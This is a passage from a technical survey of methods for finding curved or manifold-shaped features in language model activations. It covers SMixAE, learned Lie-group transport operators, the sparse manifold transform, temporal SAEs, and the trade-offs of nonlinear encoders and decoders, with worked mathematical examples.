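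The coordinates have a known meaning, such as an angle of rotation. Projecting a new image onto the manifold gives its coordinates, and choosing new coordinates generates a new image. General manifold-learning methods often can't do either, and their coordinates needn't match the real transformation parameters. Vural and Frossard get these advantages by assuming that the type of transformation is known, but nobody has a comparable formula for how a language model's activation changes from Monday to Tuesday. Vural and Frossard's extension to several patterns also assigns each image to a single class, so it doesn't cover sums of patterns.

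### Is SMixAE curved?

The design that comes closest in its stated aim is SMixAE, from Francel's 2026 paper *SMixAE: Towards Unsupervised Manifold Discovery in Language Models*. Fel and colleagues describe its architecture. The encoder first applies an affine map and a LeakyReLU, which keeps positive values and multiplies negative ones by a small factor:

$$h = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

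It then divides $h$ into parts $h_1, \dots, h_K$, one for each "expert". Each expert compresses its part into a bottleneck of $b$ numbers, $z_e = P_e h_e$. The model keeps the experts with the largest bottleneck norms, applying the limit across a batch as BatchTopK does. The decoder uses one matrix for each expert and another that all experts share:

$$\hat x = W_{\text{dec}} \sum_{e\ \text{active}} W_e^{\text{lat}} z_e .$$

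The only nonlinear map in this description is in the encoder, and it is piecewise linear. The decoder is linear because $W_{\text{dec}}W_e^{\text{lat}}$ is a product of two matrices, so each expert contributes a point in a flat subspace of at most $b$ dimensions. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that, for autoencoders in general, a linear decoder produces a flat set of reconstructions however the code varies, and only a nonlinear decoder can produce a curved one.

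So SMixAE belongs with the block designs but has a more flexible encoder. The encoder can affect both when an expert is active and which point in the expert's subspace is chosen, and the chosen points may well form a circle. But an expert needs two bottleneck numbers for a circle and three for a helix, the same as a block. Fel and colleagues raised SMixAE's synthetic score with changes that made it even more like a block design.

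A truly curved version could replace each expert's decoder matrix with a small neural network. But a flexible network could stretch or fold the coordinates and undo the change in its output, so good reconstruction wouldn't show that the coordinates are meaningful.

### Explicit coordinates in language models

Few designs for language models have explicit coordinates, and none seems to combine learned curved decoders with a sparse sum of many features. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) comes close for two known variables. It gives language models sequences of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and describes the activation as a function of the curve's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

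$$c(\mu,\sigma) \approx c(\mu_0,\sigma_0) + u(\mu) + v(\sigma).$$

Here $u$ and $v$ can follow curved paths in separate subspaces, so this is a small additive mixture of manifolds with a coordinate on each. The researchers set $\mu$ and $\sigma$ themselves, but a dictionary would have to learn both the variables and their values.

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) doesn't need such labels. Its latents are quadratic functions of the activation, and it finds a three-dimensional subspace by combining up to ten latents that interact strongly. Some of these subspaces contain curved structure, but the model doesn't provide a coordinate along that structure.

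Much recent work uses flat blocks. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) uses 1,024 four-dimensional blocks, and one variant lets a block use only its first one, two or four coordinates.

Coordinates can also be fitted after training, as Fel and colleagues did for a block featurizer trained on SDXL, an image generator. They took the points that a 16-dimensional block produced and fitted a Kohonen map, a grid that bends to follow the data while keeping neighbouring grid points close together. They then set the block to each grid point in turn and generated an image. Nearby grid points gave similar images of hats, men or cups of coffee, though the two axes had no clear meaning. This avoids the search for $\theta$ during training, but it can only map a feature that the flat block has already captured.

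## Can a model learn the transformations that move points along a manifold?

A model can learn these transformations from pairs of nearby points on the same manifold. Researchers have done this with images since the late 1990s and, more recently, with the internal features of an image classifier. Each dictionary entry is a matrix that moves points in a particular way, such as around a circle.

### From a generator to a movement

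Suppose the twelve months lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, so that going from one month to the next means turning by 30 degrees. The matrix

$$\Psi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives the direction of this motion at every point. For example, it maps $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, the direction in which a point at $(1,0)$ sets off when it moves anticlockwise. Such a matrix is called a generator. To move a point by an amount $c$, divide the movement into $N$ small steps and let $N$ grow:

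$$\left(I + \tfrac{c}{N}\Psi\right)^N \to \exp(c\Psi) = I + c\Psi + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\Psi^2 + \dots$$

The right-hand side is the matrix exponential. Here $\Psi^2 = -I$, so the series simplifies to an ordinary rotation:

$$\exp(c\Psi) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos c & -\sin c \\ \sin c & \cos c \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $c = \pi/6$, or 30 degrees, this matrix takes January at $(1, 0)$ to February at $(0.87, 0.5)$. The same matrix takes February to March, and applying it twelve times leads back to January.

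Keeping only the first two terms, $I + c\Psi$, takes less computation but moves $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.52)$, which lies outside the circle. After twelve such steps, the point is 4.3 times as far from the centre as at the start. This first-order approximation therefore works only for small movements.

A single generator can also produce a complicated path, such as the twenty-dimensional closed curve from the first section, which it traces by rotating ten planes at speeds from 1 to 10. A generator and a starting vector $v$ thus give a curved latent of the kind in the previous section, with $\gamma(\theta) = \exp(\theta\Psi)v$. The same generator can be applied to other starting vectors.

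### Learning one generator

The transformations that a generator produces form a Lie group, a continuous family whose members can be combined and undone. In *Learning Lie Groups for Invariant Visual Perception*, Rao and Ruderman (1998) asked whether a program could learn a generator from pairs of images taken before and after a transformation. They trained on tiny changes, for which the first-order approximation is accurate, and then used the learned matrix in the full exponential.

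Rao and Ruderman's first dataset had 50,000 pairs of random one-dimensional images, each 20 pixels long, that differed by a shift of half a pixel. The learned matrix was close to the correct one, which they derived analytically, and it could shift images by many pixels. They also learned rotations of small two-dimensional images. Estimating how far an image had moved was harder because the error had several local minima, so they ran gradient descent from several starting points and kept the best result.

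### A dictionary of transport operators

Real changes are often large and involve several kinds of movement at once. Culpepper and Olshausen (2009), in *Learning transport operators for image manifolds*, therefore learned a dictionary of generators $\Psi_1, \dots, \Psi_M$, which they called transport operators, and trained with the full exponential. For a pair of nearby points $x_0$ and $x_1$, they minimise

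$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|x_1 - \exp\Big(\sum_m c_m\Psi_m\Big)x_0\Big\|_2^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\sum_m\|\Psi_m\|_F^2 + \zeta\|c\|_1 .$$

The first term measures how far the transported point lands from its target. The last is an L1 penalty on the coefficients, so that a few operators explain each movement. The middle term prevents training from lowering this penalty just by enlarging the operators, and it also shrinks operators that few pairs use.

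As in ordinary sparse coding, training alternates between finding the best coefficients for a pair with the operators held fixed and taking one gradient step on the operators with those coefficients held fixed. The algorithm then deletes any operator that has shrunk to nearly zero.

Culpepper and Olshausen started with nine operators when training on points from a sphere. Six vanished during training, and the paths of the other three together outlined the sphere. Three is the right number because three generators produce all rotations in three dimensions. The method also recovered a torus in four dimensions. It couldn't capture the full shape of a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no separate inside and outside, but it could interpolate between nearby points on it. Other surfaces may pose similar problems. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (2011) points out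 that many image manifolds, including those produced by changes in 3D pose, have no explicit algebraic structure.

Culpepper and Olshausen also trained 16 operators on small patches of film from a moving camera. The largest operator shifted the patch in the main direction of motion. When they extrapolated five frames ahead, the exponential's predictions had a signal-to-noise ratio of 7, compared with 5 for the first-order approximation and 1 for assuming that nothing moved. The exponential was therefore better on real images, though most of the motion in them was simple translation.

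Computing its gradient is expensive, however. Sohl-Dickstein, Wang and Olshausen (2010), in *An unsupervised algorithm for learning Lie group transformations*, reduced the cost by writing each operator as $U\Lambda U^{-1}$, where $\Lambda$ is diagonal. Then

$$\exp(cU\Lambda U^{-1}) = U\exp(c\Lambda)U^{-1},$$

and the exponential of a diagonal matrix needs only the exponentials of its diagonal entries. For $N$ pixels, this cuts the cost of the gradient from order $N^6$, for a naive calculation, to about $N^{2.4}$.

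They also avoided many of the local minima by averaging each transformation over a range of coefficients, which blurs the image along the direction of movement, and narrowing the range as the match improved. After training on nature films, their 15 operators included translations, changes in brightness and contrast, and local versions of these, though some had no clear interpretation. Together, the operators predicted the next frame better than standard motion compensation, which assumes that each patch only shifts.

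### Combining transformations with sparse coding

Transport operators describe how one point becomes another, but they don't break either point into features. Chau, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling images with Lie group transformations and sparse coding*, added a dictionary of patterns $\phi_i$ with sparse strengths $\alpha_i$:

$$x = W R(s) W^\top \sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i + \text{noise}.$$

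The columns of $W$ span a set of planes, and $R(s)$ turns each plane by an angle that depends on the transformation parameters $s$. These rotations resemble the phase shifts in Cadieu and Olshausen's second layer. The model learns both the patterns and the planes from single images rather than pairs of images.

Chau and colleagues took ten handwritten digits from MNIST and made 60,000 copies shifted by up to seven pixels in each direction. With ten patterns and two transformation parameters, their model recovered the ten digits and the two directions of movement. Its reconstructions had a signal-to-noise ratio of 28.5, compared with 2.2 for ordinary sparse coding with the same number of patterns. In another test, the model was trained on rotations of up to 75 degrees either way and learned the full 360-degree rotation.

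The advantage was much smaller on the full MNIST dataset with 100 patterns, at 16.7 against 15.3. Ordinary sparse coding can store several versions of a digit if it has room, much as an SAE can tile a manifold. (The sparsity penalty was also lower in this comparison, so the larger dictionary may not be the only reason.)

When trained on the full dataset with ten patterns, the model learned a pattern for every digit except "1", because it could squeeze a "0" into that shape. In a language model, a flexible transformation might likewise merge two features that a researcher would want to keep apart.

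A more basic limitation is that one transformation acts on the whole image. Chau and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method, Transformational Sparse Coding, which transforms each pattern separately but uses transformations that its designers fixed in advance. For an additive mixture of manifolds, the natural model would do both:

$$x = \sum_i a_i\exp(\theta_i\Psi_i)v_i ,$$

with a learned generator for each feature. Scaling up the inference method of Chau and colleagues to this case would be difficult, because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters.

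### Operators in latent spaces

Culpepper and Olshausen suggested that transformations might be simpler in a feature space than in pixels. Connor and Rozell (2019), in *Representing Closed Transformation Paths in Encoded Network Latent Space*, tried this with an autoencoder. They trained the autoencoder, froze it while they learned transport operators between its codes, and then trained both together. On data from two concentric circles, only one of the four initial operators remained, and it was a rotation.

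For rotated MNIST digits, the images in each pair differed by six degrees. Before the final stage, the main operator could turn a digit by about 45 degrees before its appearance changed significantly. Afterwards, it could turn digits all the way round with little change. The final stage reshapes the latent space to suit the operators, but a researcher who wants to explain an existing language model can't reshape its activations. The 45-degree result may therefore be the better guide to how well operators would work on a language model.

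Connor, Fallah and Rozell (2021), in *Learning Identity-Preserving Transformations on Data Manifolds*, removed the need to know how the images in a pair are related. They paired images that were close together in the feature space of a pretrained classifier. On photographs of celebrities, some of the learned operators changed the person's hair colour, skin paleness or smile.

Connor and colleagues also trained a network to predict how far each operator can move a given point without changing its class. One operator curves the bottom of a digit, which leaves a "3" or a "5" recognizable but makes a "1" look like an "8". To test these limits, they trained a classifier on ten examples of each digit and used the operators to create variations of them. Accuracy was 81.5% with no variations, 70.4% when any operator could apply anywhere, and 93.6% with the learned limits. The operators therefore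 helped only when limited, and learning the limits required class labels.

Fallah, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *Manifold Contrastive Learning with Variational Lie Group Operators*, worked without these labels and used the features of ResNet-18, an image classifier with 512 numbers per image at the layer they used. They paired two altered versions of the same image. Some operators were most likely to apply to horses and deer, others to dogs and cats, and others to vehicles. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the case of network activations, but Fallah and colleagues trained the features together with the operators.

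### Could this work for language models?

No published work seems to have learned a sparse dictionary of matrix-exponential operators on language model activations. *Activation Transport Operators* (2025) has a similar name and also concerns language models, but it does not seem to learn such a dictionary. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) studies tangent spaces in the residual stream, the running sum of a model's layer outputs. A tangent space gives the directions in which a point can start to move along a manifold, whereas a transport operator gives a whole path.

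The method could connect the separate French and English rings of weekdays that a mixture of local linear models might learn. If the weekday lies in the same plane in both languages, a single operator can move Tuesday to Wednesday in either. The model can also freely combine operators for features in perpendicular planes, so it doesn't need a separate operator for every combination.

Suitable pairs are hard to find. Neighbouring film frames usually show the same objects after a small movement, but neighbouring tokens can have quite different features. Nearest neighbours in activation space may differ in many small ways at once. A researcher could write sentences that differ only in the month, but this requires knowing about the feature in advance. Another problem arises when a feature is present in only one point of the pair. An operator can only turn or stretch what is already in the activation,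 so it would have to build the missing feature out of other features.

Superposition causes errors even with good pairs. In a high-dimensional space, the operator that turns only the plane of perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$ is $\Psi = vu^\top - uv^\top$. It leaves everything perpendicular to the plane unchanged, but it also turns any components that other features have in the plane. Suppose the month contributes $(1, 0)$ to the plane and another feature contributes $(0, 0.5)$. A 30-degree turn gives $(0.62, 0.93)$, whereas moving only the month would give $(0.87, 1)$. The error is about half the length of the other feature's contribution.

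Memory and computing time are also obstacles. A full operator on the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama-3.1-8B has about 16.8 million entries, so a dictionary of 128 operators would have 2.1 billion. Connor and colleagues reduced the time needed to find the coefficients for 100 pairs from 101 seconds to 1.67 seconds, but at that speed, 300 million pairs would take 58 days on one machine like theirs, even in their much smaller latent spaces. Fallah and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to predict the coefficients. *Unsupervised Transformation Learning via Convex Relaxations* (2017) instead uses the first-order approximation to make learning more scalable.

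Restricting each operator to a few dimensions saves much more time. *MANGO* (Ancelin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives each operator its own group of latent coordinates. As the latent space grew from 16 to 128 dimensions, its time per training batch stayed near 0.2 seconds, while that of Connor and Rozell's method rose from 6.9 to 319.5 seconds. However, *MANGO* specifies the transformations in advance and trains the encoder to fit the groups.

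For an existing language model, the small groups could be the subspaces that a block featurizer has already learned. If the columns of $D$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one block, and $B$ is a small generator for the block's coordinates, then

$$\exp(DBD^\top) = I + D\,(\exp(B) - I)\,D^\top .$$

Applying $\exp(B)$ to the code of a six-dimensional block, instead of to the whole activation, would require the exponential of only a six-by-six matrix and would leave the other blocks unchanged. But this works only if one block contains the whole feature, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found that one block often doesn't.

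## How does the sparse manifold transform combine sparse coding with manifold embedding?

The sparse manifold transform turns each input into an ordinary sparse code, then applies a linear map that places dictionary directions close together if they represent similar inputs. Like transport operators, it uses neighbouring points, but it learns how the directions are arranged instead of how points move. Chen, Paiton and Olshausen (2018) developed it for natural video in *The Sparse Manifold Transform*.

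### Dictionary directions as landmarks

Sparse coding on image patches produces a dictionary of small striped patterns. Each pattern has a two-dimensional position, an orientation and a scale, so Chen and colleagues treat the patterns as landmarks on a four-dimensional manifold. An edge that falls between several landmarks activates all of them, and their relative strengths indicate where the edge lies on the manifold, much as in local coordinate coding.

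But a sparse code doesn't show which latents are similar. Latents 12 and 3,507 might stand for almost the same edge, so a slight movement of the image can change the code a lot. The second stage therefore multiplies the code $\alpha$ by a matrix $P$ to get $\beta = P\alpha$, where column $j$ of $P$ is the new position of landmark $j$.

Chen and colleagues learned $P$ from film, treating successive frames as neighbours. For any three frames in a row, they want

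$$P\alpha_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2}P\alpha_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}P\alpha_{t+1},$$

so that the embedded code moves in a straight line at a steady speed. This is a variant of slow feature analysis, which Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski introduced in 2002. Slow feature analysis looks for functions of the input that change as little as possible from one moment to the next without being constant. The transform penalises bends instead of movement. A coordinate that goes 1, 2, 3 over three frames has no penalty, because the middle value is the average of the other two.

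### The optimisation problem

Put the codes side by side, in time order, as the columns of a matrix $A$. Let $D$ be the matrix that subtracts from each column the average of the columns before and after it. The problem is then

$$\min_P \|PAD\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad PVP^\top = I,$$

where $V$ is the covariance matrix of the codes. Without the constraint, $P = 0$ would be a perfect solution. The constraint gives every coordinate of $\beta$ a variance of one and makes different coordinates uncorrelated.

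To solve the problem, write $Q = PV^{1/2}$. The constraint becomes $QQ^\top = I$, and the objective becomes the trace of $QMQ^\top$ with

$$M = V^{-1/2}ADD^\top A^\top V^{-1/2}.$$

The minimum occurs when the rows of $Q$ are the eigenvectors of $M$ with the smallest eigenvalues. If these eigenvectors are the columns of $U$, then $P = U^\top V^{-1/2}$. This solution is a global minimum, so the second stage avoids the local minima that make transport operators hard to train.

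For example, suppose a dictionary has one latent per month, exactly one latent is active at a time with strength 1, and the data run through the calendar repeatedly. Let $V$ be the average of $\alpha\alpha^\top$, without subtracting the mean. The smoothest row of $P$ is constant and carries no information. The next two rows are proportional to the cosine and sine of the month's angle, which advances in steps of 30 degrees, and their average squared bend is $(1 - \cos 30°)^2 \approx 0.018$. They are smoother than rows that go round the circle twice a year, for which the average is 0.25. The two smoothest non-constant coordinates therefore place the months on a circle in calendar order, even if the twelve dictionary directions are all perpendicular.

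### Several points at once, and the way back

The embedding has fewer numbers than the code, so many codes give the same $\beta$. To invert it approximately, Chen and colleagues look for a sparse, nonnegative code that fits:

$$\alpha_{\text{rec}} = \arg\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\ \|\beta - P\alpha\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_j \|p_j\|_2\,\alpha_j ,$$

where $p_j$ is column $j$ of $P$. Multiplying the result by the dictionary gives back an image.

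If several points on the manifold are active together, the inversion needs extra rows. January and July are opposite each other on the circle, as are April and October, so the positions in each pair add up to zero. The rows that go round the circle twice distinguish the pairs because they put January and July at one point and April and October at the opposite point. Chen and colleagues therefore keep more rows than locating a single point requires. In a test on a disc with 300 landmarks, 21 rows were enough to recover four points at once, with small shifts in their positions.

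This is an advantage over mixtures of local linear models, which assign each activation to one region. Chen and colleagues expect the approach to extend to features on several manifolds, as in an additive mixture, but they didn't analyse how many it could handle.

### Two tangled spirals

*Minimalistic Unsupervised Representation Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Yun et al., 2022) illustrates the two stages with points on two spirals that wind around each other in a plane. No straight line separates the spirals, so a linear map of the two raw coordinates can't separate them.

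The first stage clusters the points and replaces each one with its nearest cluster centre, or landmark, which amounts to a sparse code with one active latent. Each landmark has its own axis, so a linear map can give it any value, regardless of the values of nearby landmarks. The map can therefore separate the spirals, but the code still doesn't indicate which landmarks belong to the same spiral.

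Chen and colleagues get that information from pairs of neighbours. They make each pair by adding random noise separately to two copies of a data point, then minimise the squared distance between the embeddings of the two noisy points. The first two learned coordinates are constant along each spiral, and either one is enough to tell the spirals apart. The third and fourth change steadily along the spirals and give the position. If the noise were large enough that many pairs had one point on each spiral, the embedding would tend to merge the spirals.

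### Results on video and images

For the 2018 video experiment, Chen and colleagues filmed 53 minutes of a walk across a college campus. They learned 4,000 patterns from 20-by-20-pixel patches and embedded the codes in 200 dimensions. Individual latents fluctuated from frame to frame, while the embedded coordinates changed smoothly. The frames could still be approximately reconstructed from these coordinates, so the embedding had not simply blurred the film over time. Neighbouring patterns in the embedding were also more alike in length and orientation than neighbours chosen by comparing pixels.

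The 2022 version treated patches from the same image as neighbours and classified whole images by their nearest neighbours in the embedding. It reached 83.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, though its scores are now mainly of historical interest. Two neural network methods of the time, SimCLR and VICReg, reached 85.7% and 83.7% with similar training images, and about 90% with more heavily altered ones.

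With 500 dimensions, the embedding scored 79.4%, but replacing it with PCA, which ignores neighbours, lowered the score to 59.9%. Results on CIFAR-10 were best when all patches in an image counted as neighbours, while results on handwritten digits were slightly better when only patches up to three pixels apart did.

### Using SAE latents as landmarks

If an SAE has tiled a manifold, one could follow the transform by keeping the SAE's latents as landmarks and learning their geometry afterwards. The ten features that track the number of characters in a line of text would be a good first test. The count rises from token to token, so successive activations move along the curve and show which features are next to each other. Grouping latents by co-activation doesn't use this order, only which latents are active on the same token.

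An embedding could also help with interventions. Bhalla and colleagues point out in their work on concept manifolds that if a latent covers only a patch of a curve, increasing that latent pushes the activation off the curve. A researcher could instead choose a new position in the embedding, recover a sparse code for it and decode that code.

However, the embedding can be smooth only if the sparse codes change in a locally linear way as the input moves. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time* that when the limit on active latents is no higher than the manifold's dimension, nearby points can have different codes. The transform can still work if one latent fades out as another fades in, but not if the changes are erratic. The latents of diluted SAEs overlap irregularly, so they would make poor landmarks. An SAE that represents a circle with three directions has no landmarks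 around the circle, but the circle is already visible in the span of those directions.

No published work seems to have applied the transform to language model activations. The closest work is a word embedding in the 2022 paper, which gives each word its own latent and treats the four words on either side as its neighbours. In this embedding, "raccoon" is close to "squirrels" and "rabbits", which rarely appear next to it but occur in similar contexts. The words closest to "February" include "July", "June" and "September". This shows that the months cluster, but not that they form a ring in calendar order.

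### What counts as near in a text?

Activations at nearby positions in the text are an obvious choice of neighbours. Lubana and colleagues found that the directions spanned by up to 100 preceding tokens explain as much as 80% of an activation's variance. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) found that the similarity between activations at different positions fades more slowly with distance in deeper layers. Removing the SAE features that stay active for long stretches reduced this similarity.

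Features that persist tend to concern the subject or the wider context. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long the signal along a feature's direction lasts after the feature becomes active. The signal faded more slowly in ordinary documents than in text made up of sentences from different documents.

If the transform used successive tokens as neighbours, its smoothest coordinates would probably describe topic or style. A weekday may matter for only a token or two, and the next weekday mentioned may not be the following day. To find the ring of weekdays, a researcher might have to use nearby activations, or sentences that differ only in the day, as neighbours instead, which has the same drawbacks as it does for transport operators.

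### Temporal SAEs

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses smoothness over a text more directly, by building it into SAE training. It assigns 20% of the latents to a high-level group, which must reconstruct the activation as well as it can by itself. The other 80% help to reconstruct what is left. An extra loss makes the high-level codes of adjacent tokens similar to each other and different from those of other pairs in the batch. Separating the codes of different pairs prevents the codes from becoming constant, as the constraint on $P$ does in the transform.

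On Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B, temporal SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs. Simple classifiers trained on temporal SAE latents were better at identifying an exam question's subject and which question a token came from, with little or no loss in accuracy at identifying parts of speech.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried a plain penalty on the squared difference between adjacent codes, which is closer to slow feature analysis but has no constraint against collapse. Accuracy at identifying the subject fell by 7 points. In another variant, they paired each token with a random earlier token instead of the previous one. Accuracy at identifying which question a token came from rose by 11 points, but accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10, so the choice of neighbours again affected what the model learned.

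Temporal SAEs may not reliably separate slow latents from fast ones. When Luo and colleagues retrained them, the high-level group was smoother than the low-level group on Gemma but less smooth on Pythia. Their own design learns a separate decay rate for each latent, and its slowest latents predicted the current subject nearly as well as latents chosen using subject labels.

Other work uses longer stretches of text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains SAEs on the average activation over a span, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) proposes SAEs for chunks of text, noting that temporal SAEs still reconstruct one token at a time.

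None of these designs learns how latents are arranged on a manifold. A temporal SAE also discourages tiling within its high-level group, because a latent that covers a short stretch of a curve has to switch off when the activation leaves that stretch. The sparse manifold transform lets latents switch on and off and encourages smoothness only in the embedding.

Lubana and colleagues come closer to that idea with Temporal Feature Analysis, and they cite the sparse manifold transform among the earlier methods that motivated it. Their method splits each activation into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a sparse remainder. In two-dimensional plots of a conversation, the predicted part followed a fairly smooth path. It scored about 2 on a measure of how much a curve twists, while standard SAE codes scored 25 to 30. The plots were made with UMAP, a nonlinear method that can distort distances,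 so these scores are only indirect evidence of straight paths in the codes.

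## What do nonlinear encoders and decoders gain, and what do they cost?

In most of the designs so far, the decoder is linear and the encoder is a linear map followed by a simple rule, such as keeping the largest values. A more flexible encoder can find better codes for the same dictionary, but a nonlinear decoder changes what a latent is. If the decoder is flexible enough, good reconstruction is no longer evidence that the model has recovered the structure of the data.

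### The gap between one step and full inference

Classical sparse coding finds the best code for each data point by solving a separate optimisation problem. An SAE instead learns one encoder that computes each code in a single step. This is much faster, but the codes can be worse, a shortfall called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap vanishes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

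O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a limit on the usual encoder, a linear map followed by a fixed nonlinearity. When codes with up to $K \ge 2$ active features are compressed into fewer dimensions, this encoder cannot recover all of them, even if full sparse inference can.

A linear encoder followed by a ReLU can fail to recover feature strengths even when they are uniquely determined. For example, if three unit vectors $v_1, v_2, v_3$ lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, every point in the plane is a nonnegative combination of at most two of them, in exactly one way. To read off the strength of $v_1$ correctly in every case, the encoder needs a weight vector $w$ with $w \cdot v_1 = 1$ and $w \cdot v_2 = w \cdot v_3 = 0$. These dot products add up to 1, but they must add up to 0 because the three vectors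 do. If only one feature were active at a time, $w = v_1$ would work, because its dot product with each of the other two vectors is $-0.5$ and the ReLU would set their negative contributions to zero.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, and an encoder might do well on the codes that occur in practice. In synthetic tests with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time, O'Neill and colleagues gave each method the true dictionary. An encoder with a hidden layer (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) matched the true codes nearly 10% better than the standard encoder, and optimising each code separately did better still. The gap was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

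O'Neill and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2 Small. The MLP encoder had a reconstruction error of 5.5% with 31 active latents on average, compared with 6.1% and 36 for the standard encoder. GPT-4o then wrote explanations of 500 latents from each model, and a second copy used them to predict which examples would activate each latent. The median F1 score was 0.83 for the MLP encoder and about 0.6 for both the standard encoder and sparse coding, although sparse coding had given the best codes on synthetic data. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they trained sparse coding poorly, and say the MLP's advantage needs more investigation.

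A better encoder helps less when the dictionary is fixed. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) kept the decoders of published SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and replaced the encoders with a greedy search run separately on each activation. Unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%, and the part of the error that can't be predicted linearly from the activation hardly changed. But these dictionaries had been trained to work with one-step encoders, so training a dictionary and a stronger encoder together might help more.

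### Encoding in steps

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Valérie Costa and colleagues (2025) train the two together. Their matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) works like block orthogonal matching pursuit, but it selects single directions rather than blocks and doesn't refit earlier choices. Each step picks the direction with the largest dot product with the residual, the part still to be explained, and adds that dot product to the direction's latent.

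In the example with three directions, the correct code for the activation $2v_1 + v_2$ is $(2, 1, 0)$. An encoder that takes dot products and applies a ReLU gives $(1.5, 0, 0)$, which misses the second feature. Matching pursuit also gives $(1.5, 0, 0)$ after one step, but it gives $(1.5, 0.75, 0)$ after two and about $(1.88, 0.94, 0)$ after four, and it approaches the correct code with more steps.

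Each MP-SAE step lowers the squared error by the square of the chosen dot product, so a researcher can run fewer or more steps without retraining. A TopK SAE often gets worse if it uses more latents than it did in training. On four vision models, MP-SAE explained more variance than standard SAEs with the same number of active latents. In a preliminary test on a tiny language model trained on children's stories, the error also fell with each extra step.

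The main advantage Costa and colleagues propose is for hierarchies, such as "dog" and its breeds. They built 11 synthetic parent concepts and gave three of them three children each, for 20 concepts in total. A child could appear only with its parent, and its direction was perpendicular to the parent's. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs learned child directions that also contained the parent's, so the parent's latent was too weak whenever a child was present. This is a form of feature absorption, in which other latents take over part of what a feature's own latent should represent. Matryoshka SAEs, which train the early latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, sometimes avoided this but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered the dictionary exactly when siblings were unrelated and still did well when their correlation was 0.3. At 0.9 it kept the hierarchy but lost the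 similarity between siblings.

MP-SAE dictionaries contain more overlapping directions than standard ones, but the directions chosen for any one activation overlap less. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a companion paper, cites a result that matching pursuit can find the right components despite strong overlaps, as long as the overlaps stay within small groups of directions. Latents that tile a manifold might form such groups, so MP-SAEs could suit manifolds. However, a simple implementation compares the residual with the whole dictionary at every step, so 100 steps take about 100 times as much encoding work. The search is also greedy, so a bad early choice can lead to further bad ones.

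### Can an encoder be too strong?

Some researchers prefer simple encoders because a strong one might extract features that the network itself doesn't use. Suppose an activation holds two numbers in separate subspaces. An encoder with hidden layers could learn a latent for "the sum is 12" even if the network never adds the numbers. Training discourages such latents somewhat, because a latent must help reconstruct the activation, but it doesn't rule them out.

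O'Neill and colleagues think the restriction to linear encoders is too strict, because activations come from many layers of nonlinear computation. They cite the high interpretability scores of their MLP latents. But a latent can be easy to describe and still have no effect on the network's behaviour, so these scores aren't conclusive, and interventions would be a better test.

Stronger encoders can also fit the wrong structure. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features and adjustable overlap between them. As the overlap increased, most SAEs explained less variance. MP-SAEs explained more by using the accidental overlaps, but their latents matched the true features less well. A comparison on a real language model, where nobody knows the true features, would have shown only the better reconstruction.

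### What does a linear decoder provide?

SMixAE and all the stronger encoders above keep a linear decoder. If latent $i$ has the value $z_i$ and the direction $d_i$, setting it to zero subtracts $z_i d_i$ from the reconstruction, whatever the values of the other latents. A researcher can also steer the network by adding a multiple of $d_i$ to the activation, which shifts the activation by the same vector on every input.

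The fixed directions also let us trace a latent's effect through later weights. If a later linear map uses the weight vector $w$ to compute an output, latent $i$ contributes $z_i(w \cdot d_i)$ to that output, and we can calculate $w \cdot d_i$ without any data. O'Neill and colleagues apply this to the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activation into scores for the next token, to list the tokens that each latent makes more or less likely. The calculation covers only the latent's direct effect, not its effect through the layers in between. For a block, the same method gives a small matrix instead of a single number.

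When a decoder sums curved latents, each latent's contribution can still be removed separately, but the direction of that contribution changes with the latent's position. When a decoder feeds all the latents into one neural network, their contributions may no longer be separable. For example, if the output includes a term $z_1 z_2 v$, the effect of removing latent 1 depends on the value of latent 2. With 100 active latents, 4,950 pairs might interact this way, as might larger groups.

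### One latent that fits everything

A sufficiently flexible decoder can also make the latents meaningless. For example, an encoder could number the $n$ activations in a data set from 1 to $n$ in any order, and the decoder could trace a curve that passes through activation $i$ at $z = i$. This autoencoder would use one latent and have no reconstruction error on the data. But the latent wouldn't help explain the activations, because neighboring values could represent unrelated things. For instance, $z = 17$ might be a weekday in a French novel and $z = 18$ a bracket in a computer program.

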